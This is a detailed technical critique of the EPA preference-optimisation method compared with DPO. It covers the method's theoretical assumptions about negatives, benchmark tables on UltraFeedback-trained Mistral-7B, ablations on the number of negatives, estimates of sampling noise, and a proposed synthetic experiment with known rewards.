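The positives should be samples of people's favorites among all possible responses. In a preference dataset, they are the winners of comparisons between a few model-generated responses. Hong and colleagues argue that this is a good approximation, since only finitely many responses could be better and the winner would beat infinitely many arbitrary token sequences. But that finite number can still be huge, and if c was never in a comparison, it can't be a winner, however good it is.

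Theorem 3.3 requires the probability of perturbing y into z to equal the probability of drawing y as a negative given z. Random pixel noise has this symmetry. If the perturbation erases all information, the condition amounts to drawing negatives uniformly from all token sequences. Responses to other prompts are far from a uniform sample because they are fluent text on the topics in the dataset. Hong and colleagues do not show that these responses satisfy the condition. They note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and choose negatives by a rule of thumb from Schröder and colleagues that z should be informative about y but still leave y very uncertain. They use strong negatives to provide the information and weak negatives to add variety.

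The choice of negatives changes what EPA learns. Suppose that it uses only weak negatives, drawn independently of the prompt. The population loss is then lowest when

r_θ(x, y) = log(frequency of y among winners for x / frequency of y among weak negatives) + a constant for the prompt.

If two responses win equally often but one is twice as common among the negatives, the more common one's learned reward is lower by log 2. The learned reward therefore measures how specific a response is to its prompt at least as much as how good it is. More negatives of the same kind would not correct this, although Hong and colleagues claim in the preprint's abstract that the error vanishes. In the ICML abstract, they write only that they "adapt" an objective from recent work on energy-based models.

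EPA also has the defect that its inventors found in DPO. Adding the same constant to every log-ratio reward in the softmax leaves the fraction unchanged, so the construction in Proposition B.5 still works. The policy can lower the probability of all other responses by the same factor and move that probability to a response that is never sampled as a positive or a negative, without changing the loss. Weak negatives reduce the number of such responses, because a response to one prompt can serve as a negative for every other prompt, but they still cover a tiny part of the response space. On a finite dataset with one winner per prompt, the loss for each prompt approaches zero as the probabilities of its negatives approach zero, even if the policy gives 60% of its probability to the winner and 40% to gibberish that is never sampled.

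### The three responses again

Return to the case where annotators compare only a and b, and prefer a 75% of the time. Suppose that c, a response to some other prompt, now serves as a weak negative. Write q(a), q(b) and q(c) for the three shares of the softmax. The population EPA loss is

−0.75 log q(a) − 0.25 log q(b).

Since c never wins, the EPA loss keeps falling as q(c) goes to zero, and the shares tend to 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The policy tends to the same values because a and b have the same reference probability. DPO's loss, by contrast, did not constrain the probability of c.

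This is right if c is worthless. If c is as good as b, EPA's shortfall on the RLHF objective is 0.12, compared with about 0.02 for DPO started from the reference policy. If c has strength 12, four times that of a, the optimal policy produces it 60% of the time, and EPA's shortfall is 0.92.

EPA thus treats c as if people had compared it with a and b and never chosen it, although no one made that comparison. This is a safe guess for most mismatched responses, since a recipe, for example, doesn't answer a question about tax. It is less safe for a refusal or a request for clarification, which may suit many prompts. The weak negatives add information about what people want to the extent that the guess is true, but that information comes from an assumption about mismatched text, not from the IPM's uniqueness theorem.

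Other contrastive losses rest on different assumptions about their negatives. *Energy-Based Modelling for Discrete and Mixed Data via Heat Equations on Structured Spaces* (2024) continues Schröder's approach of perturbing the data, so its negatives are altered copies of the observed items. The infoNCA loss, which Chen, He, Su and Zhu proposed in 2024, is closer to EPA. Hong and colleagues treat it as EPA without weak negatives, a softmax over several responses to the same prompt. If annotators choose the best of a, b and c, and c is as good as b, they pick the three 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The softmax loss then has a unique minimizer even without weak negatives, at the correct policy (0.667, 0.222, 0.111).

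## The experiments comparing EPA with DPO

Hong and colleagues first checked DPO alone. They found that after training, the log-ratio rewards of responses borrowed from other prompts were not much lower than those of dispreferred responses, whereas slope-1 linearity would make them far lower.

This failure has little effect on the RLHF objective. A borrowed response starts with a minuscule probability under the reference policy, say e^−300. If its true reward is 5 below that of a typical response and β = 0.01, the optimal policy makes it rarer by a further factor of about e^500. A policy that leaves it at e^−300 badly violates the linearity, but the shortfall on the RLHF objective is an average over the responses that the policy generates, and the policy almost never generates this one. If training on borrowed responses helps, the benefit probably comes from side effects on other responses.

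### The set-up

Every run started from the same supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that has four responses to each prompt, drawn from various sources and scored by GPT-4. Hong and colleagues used it in two forms, one with all four responses and one that pairs the best response with one of the rest. They trained for three epochs (passes through the data) with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In the main comparison they fixed β at 0.01 and searched over three learning rates for each method.

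Hong and colleagues evaluated the models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo judges whether the model's response to each is better than GPT-4-turbo's own. The results are a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores responses from 1 to 10 in 80 single-turn and 80 multi-turn conversations. For each method, they compared three checkpoints and reported the one with the best MT-Bench score.

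The numbers below come from the December 2024 preprint and may differ in the ICML version. KTO, one of the baselines, learns from responses marked individually as desirable or undesirable. NCA is closely related to infoNCA, and DPO-PL extends DPO to rankings of several responses.

| Training data | Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 8.16 | 5.47 | 6.44 |
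| Pairs | DPO | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| Pairs | IPO | 12.97 | 10.13 | 7.31 |
| Pairs | KTO | 12.62 | 11.29 | 7.21 |
| Pairs | NCA | 14.64 | 11.27 | 7.39 |
| Pairs | EPA | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |
| Four responses | DPO-PL | 15.95 | 14.68 | 7.57 |
| Four responses | NCA | 15.08 | 11.85 | 7.28 |
| Four responses | infoNCA | 17.30 | 16.25 | 7.50 |
| Four responses | EPA | 22.03 | 21.44 | 7.58 |

EPA has the best score in every column for both kinds of data, although its lead over DPO-PL on MT-Bench is only 0.01. On pairs, its lead over DPO is 4.0 points in the raw win rate but only 1.8 after length control. This suggests that EPA's responses were probably longer than DPO's, and that more than half of the raw gain may come from the extra length.

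DPO was the strongest of the other methods on pairs. Similarly, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) later found that IPO, KTO and two other variants did not consistently beat DPO on a different task, writing Amazon reviews.

### Reward, divergence and training time

A method can score higher because it moves the policy further from the reference policy. To check for this, Hong and colleagues trained DPO and EPA with seven values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. They sampled 20 responses from each policy to each of MT-Bench's 80 single-turn prompts to estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy, and used GPT-4's score as the reward. At the same divergence, EPA generally had a higher reward than DPO when the divergence was high, but the two were indistinguishable when it was low.

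This comparison is better evidence than the main table because it includes both terms of the RLHF objective. It also limits the claim for EPA, since EPA showed no advantage over DPO for policies that stay close to the reference model.

Hong and colleagues also tested both methods on MT-Bench every fifth of an epoch. DPO's score began to drop quickly after the first epoch, whereas EPA's peaked at the end of the second and then declined more slowly. They attribute this to the regularizing effect of the weak negatives. This explanation is plausible, but it would also hold if DPO had a unique minimizer.

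### The number of negatives

The ablations don't show a general benefit from more negatives. We would expect one if EPA works because it approximates the energy-based model, since the sampling error in Theorem 3.3 shrinks as the number of negatives grows. Each row below gives the numbers of strong and weak negatives per preferred response.

| Strong | Weak | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
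|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9.37 | 6.74 | 6.57 |
| 1 | 0 (DPO) | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.14 | 20.55 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.63 | 15.78 | 7.57 |
| 3 | 0 (infoNCA) | 17.30 | 16.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 22.03 | 21.44 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 21.31 | 20.13 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 24.01 | 23.44 | 7.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.54 | 23.75 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 10 | 23.58 | 22.78 | 7.43 |

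With weak negatives alone, the model was barely better than the one it started from. Adding one weak negative to a strong one raised the length-controlled win rate from 17.43% to 21.14%. The rate was lower with two weak negatives, and with six it fell below DPO's. A likely reason for the decline is that the weak negatives dilute the strong one. At the start of training, the strong negative has half the weight in DPO but only an eighth when six weak negatives share the denominator, so the model learns less from the comparison that GPT-4 actually made.

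With three strong negatives, adding weak ones improves AlpacaEval results, though unevenly, up to eight. But the run with eight also has the lowest MT-Bench score of any run with a strong negative. Across the eight settings that combine strong and weak negatives, EPA beats the matching loss without weak negatives seven times on length-controlled win rate and only four times on MT-Bench. The claim that EPA "consistently" does better than DPO therefore depends on the setting. The main results use two weak negatives, which gave the best MT-Bench score with one strong negative and tied for the best with three.

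### Giving DPO similar help

In an appendix, Hong and colleagues gave DPO weak negatives by adding copies of the paired data in which a borrowed response replaced the dispreferred one. They also tried two general-purpose modifications on both the EPA and DPO losses. A margin adds a constant to the log-ratio reward of the dispreferred response, so the preferred response's reward has to exceed it by more. On-policy weighting gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to generate.

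| Method, trained on pairs | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| DPO, one added copy | 18.99 | 17.00 | 7.37 |
| DPO, two added copies | 18.49 | 18.72 | 7.42 |
| DPO with on-policy weighting | 21.90 | 21.04 | 7.56 |
| DPO with a margin | 22.33 | 20.61 | 7.67 |
| EPA, two weak negatives | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |
| EPA with on-policy weighting | 22.80 | 22.26 | 7.61 |
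| EPA with a margin | 23.00 | 22.47 | 7.68 |

Adding two copies raised DPO's raw win rate by 3.5 points, while adding two weak negatives raised EPA's by 4.0. After length control, the gains were 1.1 points for DPO and 1.8 for EPA. On MT-Bench, DPO got slightly worse and EPA slightly better.

Hong and colleagues write that this comparison can neither support nor refute their argument, because adding such pairs to DPO has no obvious theoretical link to fitting either preference model. The comparison is still useful as a control, because if a method without that theoretical justification achieves most of the AlpacaEval gain, the borrowed responses probably account for most of that gain.

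*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) also uses borrowed responses, but without invoking energy-based models. It applies the ordinary DPO loss to X-ray reports, with a random report from the same batch as the rejected response. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) classifies DPO itself as a contrastive energy-based method with two candidates. On that view, the experiments compare different numbers and kinds of negatives within one family of losses.

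The choice of negatives matters for plain DPO too. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) built 21 preference datasets that differed in the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and found it critical to take the rejected response from about two standard deviations below the mean reward for the prompt.

The margin results are even harder to reconcile with an explanation based on unique minimizers. In the earlier example, where people prefer a to b 75% of the time, DPO correctly makes a three times as likely as b. With a margin of 1.4, a value Hong and colleagues use as an illustration, the loss is lowest when a is about 8.5 times as likely as b. The margin thus moves the minimizer away from the RLHF optimum even for responses that people compared. Yet it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 4.9 points, almost three times as much as EPA did, so getting closer to the RLHF optimum is evidently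 not the only way to improve these scores.

Hong and colleagues exclude modified versions of DPO from their main baselines because the modifications could be applied to either loss. This is reasonable for comparing preference models, but less so for choosing a training method, because DPO with a margin scored higher than plain EPA on AlpacaEval and needs fewer responses per prompt. With the margin added to both losses, EPA led by 0.7 points in the length-controlled win rate and 0.01 on MT-Bench.

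### How much could be noise

With 805 prompts and a win rate near 20%, the sampling error is roughly 1.3 points per model, or a little under 2 points for the difference between two models if their errors are independent. EPA's length-controlled lead of 1.8 points on pairs is about the size of that error, while its lead of 4.7 points over infoNCA with four responses is about two and a half times the error and harder to dismiss as chance. Since all models answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt could give tighter estimates.

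Another training run could also change the scores. Hong and colleagues used two random seeds for the reward–KL and training curves, but only one for everything else. Four of them later co-wrote *GVPO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which reports results over ten seeds. Its standard deviations on five mathematics benchmarks ranged from 0.7 to 2.2 points. The tasks and training method are different, but variation of that size would make many of the comparisons in the tables above uncertain.

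Hong and colleagues chose checkpoints by MT-Bench score and then reported those same scores, which makes all of them somewhat too high. They used the same procedure for every method, so it doesn't obviously favor EPA. But EPA has an extra hyperparameter, the number of weak negatives, and they report no separate validation set for choosing it.

GPT-4 scored the training data, and a GPT-4 model judged both benchmarks. This is arguably an advantage for testing the theory, because the true reward is supposed to be the reward behind the labels. It is a weakness for testing whether people prefer EPA's answers, because a model can learn what GPT-4 in particular scores highly. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) later separated the two roles by training models on UltraFeedback and having GPT-5.5 judge them on AlpacaEval.

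EPA also uses more computation and memory than DPO, which Hong and colleagues call "a major handicap". The model scores four responses per prompt with one strong and two weak negatives, and twelve with three strong and eight weak ones, compared with two for DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised accuracy from 42.1% to 46.3%, while EPA left it at 41.9%. They describe this as a possible "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities during preference training, but EPA lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, and most of the gap between the methods comes from DPO's improvement. The two methods performed nearly equally on two other tests of knowledge and reasoning.

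### The attempt to measure slope-1 linearity

Hong and colleagues tried to test the linearity more directly. They took 500 test prompts with four responses each and compared the log-ratio rewards with GPT-4's scores. The average correlation within a prompt was 0.47 for DPO and 0.58 for EPA with one strong and two weak negatives. A correlation over four points is very noisy, but averaging over 500 prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.03, so the difference is probably real for these two trained models.

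They then fitted a line of slope 1 for each prompt, with a free intercept, and added up the squared errors. The average was 5.78 for DPO and 5.26 for EPA, or 5.01 for EPA with three strong negatives. This measure is less convincing because the training data contain no information about the scale of GPT-4's scores. The best-scored response always wins its pair, whether it leads by half a point or by four, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model a slope of 1 would mean that a one-point lead wins only 73% of the time. An untrained policy, with all its log-ratio rewards at zero, would have an error equal to the spread of the scores. Hong and colleagues do not report this error, so it is unclear how much either method improved on no training.

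Nor can the test detect the failure in Proposition B.5, because the free intercept absorbs any shift that all the compared responses share.

### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the EPA results and no later comparison that includes EPA. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) would have been a natural place for such a comparison, because it also trains a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. Its baselines include DPO and several recent improvements to it, but apparently not EPA.

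Zhang and colleagues cite the non-uniqueness result as a reason to prefer GVPO to DPO. Their method samples several responses to each prompt during training and obtains an explicit reward for each. It centers the log-ratio rewards and the explicit rewards by subtracting their respective averages over the prompt's responses, then penalizes the squared difference between them. They prove that the optimum is unique if the sampling distribution can produce every response that the reference policy can, which is again a coverage condition. Their main experiments compare GVPO with reinforcement learning methods on mathematics problems and do not include EPA.

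Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a more general reason to doubt that uniqueness explains the scores. They compared ways of learning from preferences and found that how well a method optimized its objective predicted performance better than choices that change the objective's solution. They did not study EPA, but its slower overfitting could also be an effect of optimization.

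### A test with known rewards

An experiment on a small, artificial problem could separate the effect of uniqueness from that of regularization. If every response has four tokens from a vocabulary of ten, each prompt has 10,000 possible responses. The experimenter could give each one a reward and calculate the RLHF optimum exactly. The experimenter would draw many preference labels for each pair of responses from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that unanimous labels don't create infinite reward gaps.

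The labels need to come from a scalar reward, because the linearity can only be tested against one. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses a more flexible preference model that directly predicts which of two responses wins, and such a model need not correspond to any reward.

The experimenter would train DPO, DPO with borrowed negatives, and EPA from several starting points on two datasets with equal numbers of pairs and labels. The comparison graph would be connected in one dataset and split into separate pieces in the other. The experimenter would judge each trained policy by β times its KL divergence from the optimum. If multiple minimizers explain DPO's weaker results, DPO should do about as well as EPA on the connected graph. On the disconnected graph, it should do worse, and its final policy should depend on its starting point.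 If EPA's lead is just as large on the connected graph, something else must explain it, most likely regularization.

If some of the borrowed responses were made good, the experiment would show how much EPA depends on the assumption that they are bad. The experiment would also need more variety than one base model can provide. Sun and colleagues got this variety in their study of reward models by using six base models and more than 12,000 set-ups that varied the quantity, quality and pairing of the annotations. In the artificial problem, the sum in the Infinite Preference Model has only 10,000 terms, so the experimenter could also fit that model exactly and measure how much EPA loses by approximating it.
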